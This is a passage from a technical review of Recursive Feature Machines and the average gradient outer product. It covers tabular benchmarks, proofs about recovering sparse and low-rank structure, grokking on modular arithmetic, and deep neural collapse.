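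Second, xRFM divides large datasets with a tree. It fits a kernel machine to a random sample, computes the top eigenvector of the AGOP, and splits all the examples at the median along that direction. It splits each half again in the same way until no group has more than 60,000 examples, then runs a separate RFM on each group. Because group size is capped, the total time to fit the groups grows in proportion to the number of examples, $n$. With the splitting included, the total time grows slightly faster, like $n\log n$.

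The tree also lets xRFM learn different features for different groups of data. Beaglehole and colleagues constructed a function that depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_5$ if $x_0$ is positive and on $x_9$, $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ otherwise. The original RFM can only identify all seven inputs as relevant. xRFM first split the data on $x_0$ and then found the right three inputs on each side.

It is less clear that the AGOP is the best way to choose the splits. On large regression datasets, splitting on the single most informative column, as a random forest does, gave a slightly lower average error (0.341 against 0.344). On large classification datasets, the two methods tied. Both did better than splitting along the direction of greatest variance in the inputs, though only slightly on classification.

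### Current benchmarks

xRFM's best results come from TALENT, a collection of 300 tabular datasets on which Beaglehole and colleagues compared it with 31 other methods. On the 100 regression datasets, xRFM had the best average rank, 4.7. TabPFN-v2 came next with 6.6, and CatBoost, the best of the gradient-boosted tree methods, had 7.8. TabPFN-v2 is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that takes in a new table's training examples and makes predictions without further training. xRFM's typical error was 0.311 standard deviations of the answers, compared with 0.373 for a Laplace kernel without feature learning.

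On classification, TabPFN-v2 did better than xRFM on the smaller two-class datasets, with an average rank of 5.0 against 8.8. xRFM came first on two-class datasets with more than 10,000 examples, but TabPFN-v2 was at a disadvantage there because the benchmark's code gave it only 10,000 examples from each dataset to avoid running out of memory.

Results are weaker on TabArena, a benchmark with 13 regression and 38 classification datasets. Beaglehole and colleagues ran a reduced version called TabArena-Lite. The benchmark ranks methods by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win on about 64% of datasets. Each score below is for a method that averages the predictions of several tuned versions, and scores are comparable only within a column.

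| Method | Type | Regression | Multi-class | Two-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xRFM | kernel machine | 1563 | 1357 | 1310 |
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 1558 | 1441 | 1364 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 1602 | 1418 | 1398 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 1470 | 1377 | 1372 |
| TabPFN-v2 | foundation model | 1377 | 1419 | 1313 |
| RealMLP | neural network | 1721 | 1359 | 1461 |

xRFM performs about as well as boosted trees on regression but worse than all three of them on classification. It makes predictions quickly, taking 0.7 seconds per 1,000 regression examples, compared with 7.7 seconds for RealMLP.

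xRFM's results also depend heavily on tuning. With default settings, its regression score drops to 1236, 268 points below a single tuned version, so someone who runs it without tuning shouldn't expect results like those in the table.

Beaglehole and colleagues found that the choice of datasets didn't explain the gap between the two benchmarks, since xRFM still came first in regression and two-class classification under TALENT's procedure on the datasets that appear in both. They suggest that TabArena's stronger competitors, different tuning procedure and different error measures may be responsible. TabArena scores classifiers on predicted probabilities or rankings, whereas TALENT counts correct answers. If these explanations are right, the TabArena results are probably the better guide for choosing between well-tuned methods.

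All these figures come from xRFM's developers, and outside comparisons are scarce. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a third-party ranking whose scores appear to come from TabArena's public leaderboard, places xRFM 15th. Its score of 1350 is just below XGBoost's 1375, with overlapping error margins, and it is the highest-ranked method that is neither tree-based nor a neural network. TabArena is not fully independent of xRFM, because David Holzmüller is an author of both.

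The ranking is broadly consistent with *TabArena*, the paper that introduced the benchmark. It found that boosted trees remain strong, neural networks have caught up with them when given more computing time, and foundation models do best on smaller datasets. Foundation models have improved since xRFM was tested. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2 among the models now on TabArena, and *FTFM* (2026) reports that a new foundation model ranks in the top three of 72 methods on the classification datasets. xRFM's lead over TabPFN-v2 in regression therefore doesn't show that it beats current foundation models.

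### Selecting virus variants

RFM can also help choose inputs for another model. *CAPYBARA* (Orsinelli-Rivers, Beaglehole and Einav, 2026) used it to predict how well people's antibodies block different variants of the influenza virus. Laboratories measure this by diluting a blood sample until it no longer stops the virus from clumping red blood cells. Each study tests only some variants, so the aim is to predict a person's result for an untested variant from their results for tested ones, using other studies that measured both the untested and the tested variants.

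The data came from 25 vaccine and infection studies between 1997 and 2023, with about 200,000 measurements from 3,855 people. Within each study, RFM predicted the result for the target variant from the results for the other variants. Orsinelli-Rivers and colleagues ran five rounds with a ridge term of $10^{-5}$ and set the bandwidth from the distances between training examples. They then kept every variant whose entry on the AGOP's diagonal was above 0.1. They could use a fixed threshold because every column is on the same logarithmic scale, though it would be hard to justify for columns in different units.

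Ridge regression (a linear method), not RFM, made the predictions from the selected variants. A further step combined the predictions from different studies, giving more weight to those with smaller estimated errors. The predictions were off by a factor of about two on average, making them about as accurate as the laboratory test itself.

The main analysis took about 20 minutes with RFM and about 300 minutes with the earlier approach, which tried random sets of five variants and checked each on held-out data. RFM also gave better predictions and did not require fixing the number of variants in advance. This is good evidence that the AGOP's diagonal can speed up the selection of inputs, although random search is a fairly weak baseline and Beaglehole is one of RFM's developers.

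### One layer of features

The basic RFM learns a single matrix and applies it to the input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that this corresponds only to the first layer of a neural network. Deeper layers compute new features from earlier ones, which a matrix acting on the input can't do.

For example, suppose the target function depends only on an input's distance from the origin, and the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction. The function varies equally in every direction on average, so its AGOP is a multiple of the identity matrix. Even with a perfect estimate of that AGOP, RFM would change only the kernel's effective bandwidth. A deep network could compute the squared distance in its early layers and then learn a function of that one number.

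This limitation mattered little on the original tabular benchmarks, where RFM matched or beat deep networks while using only features of the input. It matters more for photographs, where an object can appear at different positions, so the relevant pixels change from image to image. Researchers have since tried to get around it either by stacking several RFMs in layers (Deep RFM) or by running RFM on the activations of a language model, which has already computed many layers of features.

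## When is the method proved to find the right directions?

The first proofs about where RFM's loop ends up are for linear predictors. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave them in January 2024 in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, showing that linear RFM generalises a classical method for sparse problems. The paper appeared in *PNAS* in March 2025.

### Sparse solutions

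With fewer equations than unknowns, a linear system usually has infinitely many solutions. Sparse regression looks for one with few nonzero entries. Iteratively reweighted least squares does this through a series of easier problems. Given the current solution $z^{\text{old}}$, it finds the $z$ that satisfies the equations and minimises

$$\sum_j \frac{z_j^2}{|z_j^{\text{old}}|^{2-p}} .$$

A small entry gets a large penalty, so it shrinks further in the next round. Once the solution stops changing, each nonzero term equals $|z_j|^p$. The sum is then the total of the absolute values for $p=1$ and the number of nonzero entries for $p=0$.

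Linear RFM follows the same steps. The predictor $f(x) = z^\top x$ has gradient $z$ everywhere, so the diagonal of its AGOP contains the squares $z_j^2$. If the kernel weights input $j$ by $(z_j^2)^\beta$, the next fit minimises the sum above with $p = 2-2\beta$. Using the AGOP itself ($\beta=1$) gives $p=0$, and using its square root gives $p=1$. (The paper multiplies the inputs by the matrix instead of putting it in the kernel, so its exponents are half of these.)

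For the single equation $2w_1 + w_2 = 2$ with $\beta=1$, the solution of smallest norm is $(0.8, 0.4)$, whose squared entries are 0.64 and 0.16. The next solution is proportional to $(0.64\times 2,\ 0.16\times 1)$, and scaling it to satisfy the equation gives about $(0.94, 0.12)$. Another round gives $(0.996, 0.008)$. Each round squares the ratio of the second entry to the first and then halves it, so the solution approaches $(1,0)$.

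The solution $(0,2)$ is as sparse as $(1,0)$, but the loop reaches $(1,0)$ because $w_1$ has the larger coefficient in the equation. If the loop started from a solution whose second entry was more than twice the first, it would reach $(0,2)$ instead. The loop can therefore reach a sparse solution that didn't generate the data, and finding the one that did takes more equations.

With the full AGOP, the loop would stop after the first step here. For $z = (0.8,0.4)$ the full AGOP is $zz^\top$, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the next solution must be a multiple of $(0.8,0.4)$, and only $(0.8,0.4)$ itself satisfies the equation. The smallest-norm fit and the full AGOP both treat all rotations of the input alike, so neither favors a solution along a coordinate axis. Keeping only the diagonal makes the method favor such solutions.

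### Low-rank matrices

The full AGOP is useful when the unknown is a matrix. Matrix completion is the task of filling in the missing entries of a matrix known to have low rank, meaning that few of its stretching factors (singular values) are nonzero. Radhakrishnan and colleagues treat each row as a separate input and average the outer products over rows. For a candidate matrix $Z$, this average is $Z^\top Z$ up to a constant, and it can have many nonzero eigenvalues. Reweighting then shrinks the weaker directions, as it shrank the smaller entry above.

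Their example is a 3-by-3 matrix of ones in which only the first row and the first column are known:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & ? & ?\\ 1 & ? & ? \end{pmatrix}.$$

A standard approach minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. It fills each gap with $\tfrac12$, because the nuclear norm is then 2.83, compared with 3 for the matrix of ones. The result has rank 2 (the paper lists it as 3, but the last two rows are equal). With $\beta=1$, linear RFM first fills the gaps with 0, then repeatedly replaces each filled-in value $q$ with $(1+2q)/3$. The values go 0, 0.33, 0.56, 0.70 and approach 1, so linear RFM recovers the rank-one matrix.

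The paper's general guarantee is weaker than its title suggests. If the loop stops changing at some $Z$, that $Z$ is a critical point of a sum of penalties on the singular values, subject to the known entries, but it need not be the true matrix. The penalty is the singular value itself for $\beta=\tfrac12$ and essentially its logarithm for $\beta=1$. The theorem requires adding a small positive constant to every eigenvalue. For $\beta$ between $\tfrac12$ and 1, convergence follows from earlier work by Mohan and Fazel (2012) on reweighted least squares.

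Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove recovery of the true matrix only for special patterns of known entries. One result covers a square matrix of rank $r$ with $r$ fully known rows and $r$ known entries in every other row. If every column has fewer than $r$ zeros and the loop with $\beta=2$ converges, it finds the true matrix. They conjecture that recovery also holds with high probability when enough entries are observed at random, under the usual assumptions about the matrix.

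The loop can also diverge. In one example, the first row of the matrix is $(1, 0)$ and the second is $(?, 1)$, where $?$ is the missing entry. No value of that entry gives a rank-one matrix, because the determinant is always 1. With $\beta=2$ and almost any starting matrix that has off-diagonal entries, the loop drives the missing entry to infinity. A very large entry makes the matrix nearly rank one relative to its size.

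The best exponent depended on the problem: $\beta=\tfrac12$ for noiseless sparse regression and $\beta=1$ for matrix completion. In matrix completion, linear RFM with $\beta=1$ needed up to thousands fewer known entries than deep linear networks or nuclear norm minimisation. The exponent plays a role similar to depth, because a linear network with $L$ layers that fits the data with the smallest possible weights minimises the same objective as linear RFM with $\beta = 1-1/L$. Gradient descent doesn't always find those weights.

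### One round of kernel regression

A linear predictor has the same gradient everywhere, so these results don't show what happens when the target is curved. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues proved that the AGOP of a single kernel regression can recover the central subspace of a multi-index model $f(x) = h(Ux)$, where $U$ has $r$ rows. The theorem assumes the following:

- The $d$ inputs are independent, and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability.
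- $h$ is a polynomial. Its degree and $r$ stay fixed as $d$ grows, and the answers may include Gaussian noise.
- The kernel is a smooth function of the dot product $x^\top x'$ divided by $d$, with no negative derivatives at zero. Polynomial and exponential kernels qualify, and so does the Gaussian kernel on these inputs. The Laplace kernel, the usual choice for RFM, doesn't qualify because of its sharp peak.
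- The relevant directions are spread over many inputs.

The last condition limits a quantity called coherence, $\mu = \tfrac{d}{r}\max_i \lVert U_{:,i}\rVert^2$, where $U_{:,i}$ is the $i$th column of $U$. Coherence ranges from 1, when every input contributes equally to the subspace, to $d/r$, when the subspace contains a coordinate axis. The theorem allows it to grow somewhat faster than $\sqrt d$, but a function of $x_1$ alone has $\mu = d$, which violates the condition. Each input is $\pm 1$, so every power of $x_1$ equals either 1 or $x_1$, whereas a combination of many inputs behaves almost like a normal variable.

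The number of examples is $n = d^{p+\delta}$, where $p$ is a whole number and $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. There are roughly $d^p/p!$ products of $p$ different inputs, each with its own coefficient in the target. The $n$ examples are enough to estimate the coefficients up to degree $p$, but not those of degree $p+1$. Kernel regression therefore learns only the part of the target up to degree $p$.

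If that low-degree part varies along every relevant direction, the top $r$ eigenvectors of the fitted predictor's AGOP span the central subspace, with an error that vanishes as $d$ grows. One of the target functions in the experiments shows why this can happen before the predictions are accurate:

$$f(x) = z + \frac{z^4 - 6z^2 + 3}{\sqrt{24}}, \qquad z = u^\top x,\quad d = 100 .$$

The two terms are nearly uncorrelated, and each has a variance of about 1. With between 100 and 10,000 examples, the theory predicts that regression learns only $z$, so its mean squared error is about half the target's variance. The AGOP is still close to $uu^\top$, because the gradient of $z$ is $u$ everywhere. Learning the degree-four term would take on the order of $100^4$ examples, or 100 million.

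The proof generalises this reasoning. It first shows that the AGOP of the fitted predictor is close to the AGOP of the target's low-degree part. That part is nearly a function of $Ux$, so its AGOP lies almost entirely within the central subspace. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, a small error in a matrix rotates its top eigenvectors only slightly if their eigenvalues are well separated from the others.

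Recovering several directions takes much more data than recovering one. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so with $p=1$ the AGOP can reveal at most one direction. The theorem can guarantee two or more only when $p \geq 2$, which requires more than $d^2$ examples.

The single direction for $p=1$ can also be computed without a kernel machine, because its entries are the averages of $y\,x_i$ for each input. When the answers are $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, this direction is half the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. In that case, the theorem gives no reason to prefer the AGOP to a difference of means.

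The error bound also shrinks slowly. At the most favourable $\delta$ it falls as $d^{-1/4}$, up to constants, and $d^{-1/4}$ is 0.32 for $d=100$ and 0.1 for $d=10{,}000$. In the experiments, the angle to the true subspace became small while the test error was still large, and further rounds of RFM reduced both substantially.

These later improvements lack a proof. Zhu and colleagues show that one update of the kernel magnifies the relevant directions and leaves the others nearly unchanged. They conjecture that the next fit then behaves as if the inputs had fewer dimensions. Their formula gives a drop from $d$ dimensions to about $d^{7/8}$ at best, for example from 100 to 56, so one more round would bring only a modest gain even if the conjecture is true.

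### When one round is not enough

The low-degree part of a target may leave out some of the relevant directions. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, study the example

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_1x_2x_3x_4 .$$

With about $d$ examples, regression learns $x_1 + x_2$, and its gradients contain no usable information about $x_3$ or $x_4$. The paper's algorithm finds $x_3$ and $x_4$ by repeating the fit. It is a version of RFM that keeps only the diagonal of the AGOP, draws new data in every round and rescales the weights to a fixed total. It also adds a small constant to every weight, so an input that it wrongly drops in one round can return in a later one.

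The first round gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ large weights. Multiplying by inputs that already have large weights adds little difficulty, so $x_1x_2x_3$ becomes about as easy to detect as a linear term in $x_3$. Once $x_3$ has a large weight, the same applies to $x_4$. In an experiment with 500 inputs and a Laplace kernel, the algorithm identified $x_3$ and $x_4$ within ten rounds, using about 270 examples per round.

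The number of examples needed depends on the target's leap complexity, or leap. The leap is the largest number of new inputs that any product in the target adds to those before it, when the products are ordered to make this number as small as possible. It is 1 for the function above, 2 for $x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ and 3 for $x_1x_2x_3$ alone.

Zhu and colleagues prove that slightly more than $d^{k-1/2}$ examples per round are enough to learn a target of leap $k$ in a fixed number of rounds. The inputs are again random signs, and the target is a polynomial in relatively few of them. With too little data for the whole target, the algorithm learns only the part that needs less data. Given about $d$ examples, it learns every term of $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_3x_4x_6$ except the last, which introduces two new inputs at once.

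The method needs fewer examples, by half a power of $d$, because it can distinguish relevant inputs from irrelevant ones while the weights of both are still small. With $d^{p+\delta}$ examples, inputs that appear only in terms of degree $p+1$ get weights of order $d^{-2(1-\delta)}$, while irrelevant inputs get weights of order $1/d$. The relevant inputs have the larger weights once $\delta$ exceeds one half, even though the predictor hasn't learned the terms that contain them.

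The 2025 and 2026 results cover different targets. The multi-round theorem requires the relevant directions to be coordinate axes, and the coherence condition in the one-round theorem excludes such directions. There is only a conjecture, supported by experiments, for rotated directions and several rounds. When Zhu and colleagues applied a random rotation to the four-input example and used the full AGOP, the algorithm still found the right subspace, but it needed more data and about 40 rounds instead of 10.

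### Comparison with neural networks

For networks, Zhu and colleagues cite a result by Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz (2023) on two-layer networks trained by a form of stochastic gradient descent. About $d^{\max(k-1,\,1)}$ training steps are enough for a target of leap $k$, and each step uses a new example. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the requirements are:

| Target | Leap | Fixed kernel | Reweighted kernel | Two-layer network |
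|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 1 | $d^4$ | $d^{1/2}$ | $d$ |
| $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 2 | $d^4$ | $d^{3/2}$ | $d$ |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | $d^3$ | $d^{5/2}$ | $d^2$ |

Compared with a fixed kernel, reweighting saves the most data when the target can be built up one input at a time. Networks have the better guarantee for leaps of 2 or more. The amounts of data in both guarantees are sufficient, but either method may need less.

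The kernel method compares better with neural networks in the experiments than in the theory. With 100 inputs and the leap-2 target in the table, it had a lower test error than fully connected networks of two to six layers. The networks were trained with the Adam optimiser instead of the procedure in the theorem, and the constants ignored in the theory matter at 100 inputs. The amount of data may also have differed. The networks got $2n$ examples, while the kernel method drew $n$ new ones in each round. Ten rounds would have used $10n$ examples if none was repeated.

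The kernel method's advantage disappeared on less artificial inputs. The kernel methods and the networks performed similarly when the target was still the four-input polynomial but the inputs were 200 randomly chosen pixel values from CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Distance from language-model activations

None of these theorems applies to the activations of a language model. The proofs require inputs that are independent random signs, whereas activations are continuous, correlated and vary in scale. Correlation is a serious departure from this assumption because it can make an AGOP point along directions that hardly occur in the data. Zhu and colleagues call their data assumptions a "simplification of reality". Their 2025 paper includes a result for independent normal inputs, but it covers only the weights of single coordinates and excludes the Laplace kernel.

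The one-round theorem also requires far more examples than the story experiments used. For an activation vector with 4,096 entries, it requires more than 4,096 labelled examples to guarantee one direction and more than 16 million to guarantee two. The story experiments by Scherbakov and colleagues used between 8 and 128 stories on each side of a concept. Fewer examples may be enough in practice if the activations vary mainly along a small number of directions, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

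The proofs also assume that the label is a low-degree polynomial of a few combinations of the inputs. For a concept such as deception, nobody knows whether the label depends on the activations in this way. One could at least test the method on realistic inputs by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment with activations. This would involve labeling real activations with a chosen function of a few known directions, then checking whether RFM recovers those directions.

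## Does the method reproduce grokking and neural collapse?

Researchers have also tested whether RFM reproduces surprising behaviour first seen in neural networks. One example is grokking, in which accuracy on test data rises long after accuracy on the training data has reached 100%. Another is neural collapse, in which the last layers of a network map all the training examples of a class to almost the same point. RFM doesn't use gradient descent, so if it shows the same behaviour, gradient descent isn't necessary for that behaviour.

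### A star in the corner

Radhakrishnan and colleagues produced grokking with a smaller, less balanced version of their star experiment. The training set had 500 photographs of airplanes and 53 of trucks. A small star in the upper left corner was white or black depending on the class. The test set had 800 photographs of each class.

A network with two hidden layers quickly reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training photographs, while its test accuracy stayed at about 80%. With further training, the first layer came to amplify the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%. RFM fitted the training photographs perfectly in every round, but its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% as the rounds went on. (Always answering "airplane" would score 50%.)

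This set-up makes a delay likely, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose the imbalance and the star for that reason. A model can memorise 53 trucks without using the star, but once it relies on the star, it can get every test answer right. A task in which no single input determines the answer would be a harder test.

### Modular arithmetic

The standard task for studying grokking is modular arithmetic. Modulo 61, for example, 40 + 30 is 9, the remainder after dividing 70 by 61. Mallinar and colleagues trained RFM on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61. For addition, there are 3,721 possible pairs of numbers, and the model has to predict the sums of the remaining pairs after training on a random subset.

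The model receives each number as a list of 61 entries, with a 1 marking the number's position and 0s elsewhere. An input contains two numbers, so it has 122 entries, and an output has 61. In this encoding, 40 is no closer to 41 than to 3.

An ordinary kernel can compare two pairs only by how many numbers they share. Pairs that share exactly one number must have different sums, and different pairs with the same sum, such as (40, 30) and (41, 29), share none. The training examples most similar to a test pair by this measure therefore all have a different sum from it.

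Mallinar and colleagues used two kernels, each with the adjustable matrix $M$:

$$K_M(x,z) = (x^\top M z)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad K_M(x,z) = \exp\bigl(-\lVert x-z\rVert_M^2/2.5\bigr).$$

They fitted the training answers exactly in every round, without a ridge term, and set $M$ to the square root of the AGOP.

For about the first eight rounds with the quadratic kernel, test accuracy was near zero and the test loss hardly changed. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. The training loss was zero throughout, so it did not predict the change.

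The test loss was flat before this jump, just as accuracy was, so the way accuracy is scored doesn't explain the jump. Some researchers have argued that sudden jumps in ability are artefacts of scoring, because accuracy doesn't measure how close a wrong answer is to correct. The loss on the correct output alone followed the same curve, so averaging over all 61 outputs didn't hide progress either. The artefact explanation may still apply to the effect of training set size. For addition modulo 97, final accuracy rose sharply when the training set reached about 25% of all pairs, while the test loss improved gradually.

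### The learned matrix

After training on addition or subtraction, the matrix has the form

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} A & C^\top \\ C & A \end{pmatrix},$$

where each block is 61 by 61. Block $A$ has one value on its diagonal and another everywhere else. Block $C$ is circulant, which means that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. (Mallinar and colleagues also use the term for blocks whose rows shift to the left.) For three numbers,

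$$C = \begin{pmatrix} c_0 & c_1 & c_2\\ c_2 & c_0 & c_1\\ c_1 & c_2 & c_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

An entry of $C$ depends only on its column number minus its row number, and this is what makes the matrix useful for addition. For two pairs $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$ with no number in common, the quadratic kernel is

$$\bigl(c_{a-b'} + c_{a'-b} + \text{constant}\bigr)^2 .$$

The two subscripts are equal exactly when $a+b = a'+b'$ modulo 61. If the $c$'s are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the constant is zero, the square averages 1.33 when the sums match and 1.17 when they don't. Pairs with the same sum are now more similar on average, although they share no number.

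This argument doesn't depend on particular values of $c$, and Mallinar and colleagues confirmed that random ones work. They filled $C$ with a random circulant block, transformed the inputs with the resulting matrix, and trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel machine on them, which did better than RFM with its learned matrix. Forcing $C$ to be exactly circulant in each round of RFM also made the jump come earlier. These are the strongest results in the study, because the researchers changed the matrix and observed the effect on accuracy.

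For multiplication and division, the learned matrix shows no obvious pattern until you reorder its rows and columns. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so every nonzero number is a power of 2, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. The same is true modulo 61. Sorting the rows and columns by exponent therefore reveals circulant blocks again.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) summarises a later group-theoretic analysis, *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026). According to this analysis, RFM generalises on algebraic tasks by recovering the transformations that don't change the answer, such as adding 1 to one number and subtracting 1 from the other. It can do so only if the training set breaks the data's symmetry.

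### Progress before the jump

Mallinar and colleagues tracked two measures of the features. Circulant deviation is the variation of the entries along the wrapped diagonals of $C$, divided by the sum of the squared entries of $C$, so it is zero for an exactly circulant block. AGOP alignment is the cosine similarity between the current matrix and the final one. Both measures improved steadily during the first rounds, while test accuracy was still near zero, so the jump in accuracy followed a gradual change in the features.

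But neither measure could have predicted the jump, because computing circulant deviation requires knowing what structure to look for, and computing AGOP alignment requires the final matrix.

### The link to a Fourier algorithm

Earlier work, including a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues, had found that networks do modular addition with a Fourier algorithm. It places each number $a$ on the unit circle in the complex plane, $a/61$ of the way around. Multiplying two of these points adds their angles, and a full turn returns to the start, so the product represents the sum modulo 61. The algorithm repeats this at other frequencies, with angles of $2a/61$ of a turn, $3a/61$ and so on, then compares the products with the points for each possible answer. The contributions from the different frequencies add up for the right answer and cancel for the others.

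Circulant matrices fit this algorithm because their eigenvectors are the Fourier vectors. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a quadratic kernel machine with certain block-circulant matrices computes exactly this algorithm for subtraction. The theorem requires every possible pair as training data and a separate, hand-built matrix for each possible answer, whereas RFM learns a single matrix from some of the pairs. Because no pairs are held out, the only new inputs the theorem covers are ones that never occur in the task, such as lists of arbitrary real numbers. The theorem assumes block-circulant matrices and does not derive them from RFM's updates, although *Spectral Entropy Collapse* cites it as proof that RFM learns them.

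The solution also differs from the multi-index models in most theory about the AGOP. Modular addition can be written as a function of only four combinations of the inputs, two coordinates on a circle for each number, but RFM and the networks in the study learned full-rank matrices, so grokking here doesn't come from finding a small subspace.

### Grokking in networks

Mallinar and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on half of the pairs. The first layer's neural feature matrix (NFM) became block-circulant too, and its correlation with the square root of the AGOP was 0.92 to 0.96 for the four operations. When trained on 17.5% of the pairs, networks given inputs transformed by a random circulant matrix reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs (passes through the training data), while networks given the original inputs had not reached it after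 3,000.

In another experiment, networks trained by gradient descent without a penalty on their weights did not grok, while networks trained with weight decay did. Replacing weight decay with a penalty on the trace of the AGOP (the sum of its diagonal entries) also produced grokking. The Neural Feature Ansatz (NFA) predicts that the two penalties have similar effects, because under the NFA the size of the weights depends on the size of the AGOP.

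Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, use nearly the same penalty, called GrokAlign. They add small random noise to the inputs and penalise the resulting change in output. When the noise is very small, this amounts to penalising the AGOP's trace. On five tasks, with ten random starts each, GrokAlign shortened the time to grokking by a factor of 1.5 to 20. On modular addition, the average time fell from 265 epochs to 166.

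Both experiments are good evidence that a network's sensitivity to its inputs affects when it groks. But the trace is the total sensitivity over all directions, so neither experiment tests whether a layer's weights match the AGOP in each direction.

Researchers also disagree about why networks grok late. A common explanation is that networks first fit the training data in the lazy regime, with nearly fixed features, and begin to learn features only later. Mallinar and colleagues reject this as a general explanation because RFM's features improve from the start. Their result shows that grokking can happen without a lazy phase, but networks could still have one. The evidence from their own networks was mixed. AGOP alignment improved early for all four operations, but circulant deviation improved only after a delay for addition and subtraction.

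RFM may not match neural networks on every version of such tasks. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified RFM to close a gap with networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

### When examples are few and far apart

Modular arithmetic has no smooth surface between its training examples, and small tables of data can be similar. Walker and colleagues call data sparse, relative to a type of model, if a suitable model can change its loss on each training example without affecting the others. They prove that if the size of the model's slopes and offset at each example is limited, the training loss is lowest when the Jacobian at every example $x_i$ has the form

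$$J(x_i) = c_i\, x_i^\top .$$

The output then changes only along the direction of the example itself. They call this normal alignment. Substituting it into the definition of the AGOP gives

$$G = \frac1n\sum_i \lVert c_i\rVert^2\, x_i x_i^\top .$$

This is the matrix used in principal component analysis, except that its terms are weighted and the mean is not subtracted. The training answers affect it only through the weights $\lVert c_i\rVert^2$. If those weights are equal, the AGOP ranks directions by how far the inputs extend along them, and its top eigenvector contains no information about the task.

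Walker and colleagues also claim that once RFM's matrix is a weighted sum of the $x_i x_i^\top$, it stays one in every later round. This seems too strong. Take two training examples, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and start from $M = I$, which is the sum of their outer products. With a Laplace kernel, the gradient at each example points along the line between them, so the next matrix is a multiple of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

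while every weighted sum of the two outer products is diagonal. The formula for RFM's gradient supports a weaker statement, that the matrix stays within the span of the training inputs.

The modified algorithm starts from the covariance matrix of the inputs instead of the identity matrix. On the older tabular benchmark, it was slightly less accurate than RFM (83.2% against 84.9%), but small deliberate changes to the input flipped fewer of its correct answers (68.3% against 71.6%). Its average normal alignment was 0.38, against 0.31 for RFM, where 1 is perfect, so both methods are far from the ideal that the theory describes on these tables.

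On 51 tasks from a newer benchmark, they used validation data to choose the starting matrix from the identity, the covariance matrix and mixtures of the two. The identity gave the lowest validation error on 34 tasks. On the other 17, the chosen alternative lowered the error by 5.27% on average, but this figure is biased upwards because they chose the matrix using the same validation data.

### Neural collapse

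Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. When a classifier continues to train after fitting its data, the last hidden layer's activations for each class converge to their average, and the class averages spread out at equal angles to each other. With ten classes, the cosine between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, is −1/9. Later studies found a similar pattern developing gradually over several layers, which researchers call deep neural collapse.

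Most theoretical explanations ignore the training inputs. They treat the last-layer activations as numbers that training can choose freely, and show that the collapsed arrangement minimises the loss. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, looked for an explanation that includes the data. They used Deep RFM, an earlier extension of RFM to several layers. Each layer of their version works as follows:

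1. Scale every example's activations to length one.
2. Fit a kernel machine that predicts the class from them.
3. Compute the kernel machine's AGOP, $M$, and multiply the activations by $M^{1/2}$.
4. Multiply the result by a random matrix and apply a nonlinear function, such as ReLU or a cosine.

The random matrices never change, so the AGOP is the only part of a layer's transformation that depends on the class labels.

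Beaglehole and colleagues ran Deep RFM on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN. They measured collapse as the spread within classes divided by the spread between class averages. After 18 layers, the activations were close to the fully collapsed pattern, even on SVHN, where some classes are much larger than others. Only multiplying by $M^{1/2}$ lowered the ratio, and the random step increased it.

A linear predictor shows why this happens. Suppose $f(x) = \beta^\top x$ gives the correct label $y$ for every training example. Its AGOP is $\beta\beta^\top$, and multiplying an example by it gives

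$$\beta\beta^\top x = \beta y ,$$

which depends only on the label. Every class collapses to a point in one step. (Using the square root of the AGOP has the same effect.)

The same calculation shows that collapse is little evidence of generalisation. If the training examples are linearly independent, a linear predictor can fit any labels, including random ones. With random labels, the training examples would collapse just as completely, but the predictor would have learned nothing useful for new data.

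The first theorem in the paper extends this argument to nearly linear kernels. If the data has at least as many dimensions as examples, and the kernel is close enough to linear compared with the random step, the distance from the collapsed pattern shrinks by at least a fixed proportion in each layer, up to a small error. The theorem holds for any labels.

A second theorem concerns kernel regression that optimizes the similarity matrix as well as the coefficients. Among matrices with ones on the diagonal, no negative entries and no negative eigenvalues, the best one gives similarity 1 to examples in the same class and 0 to examples in different classes. Beaglehole and colleagues argue informally that RFM moves towards this solution but don't prove it.

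### Collapse in trained networks

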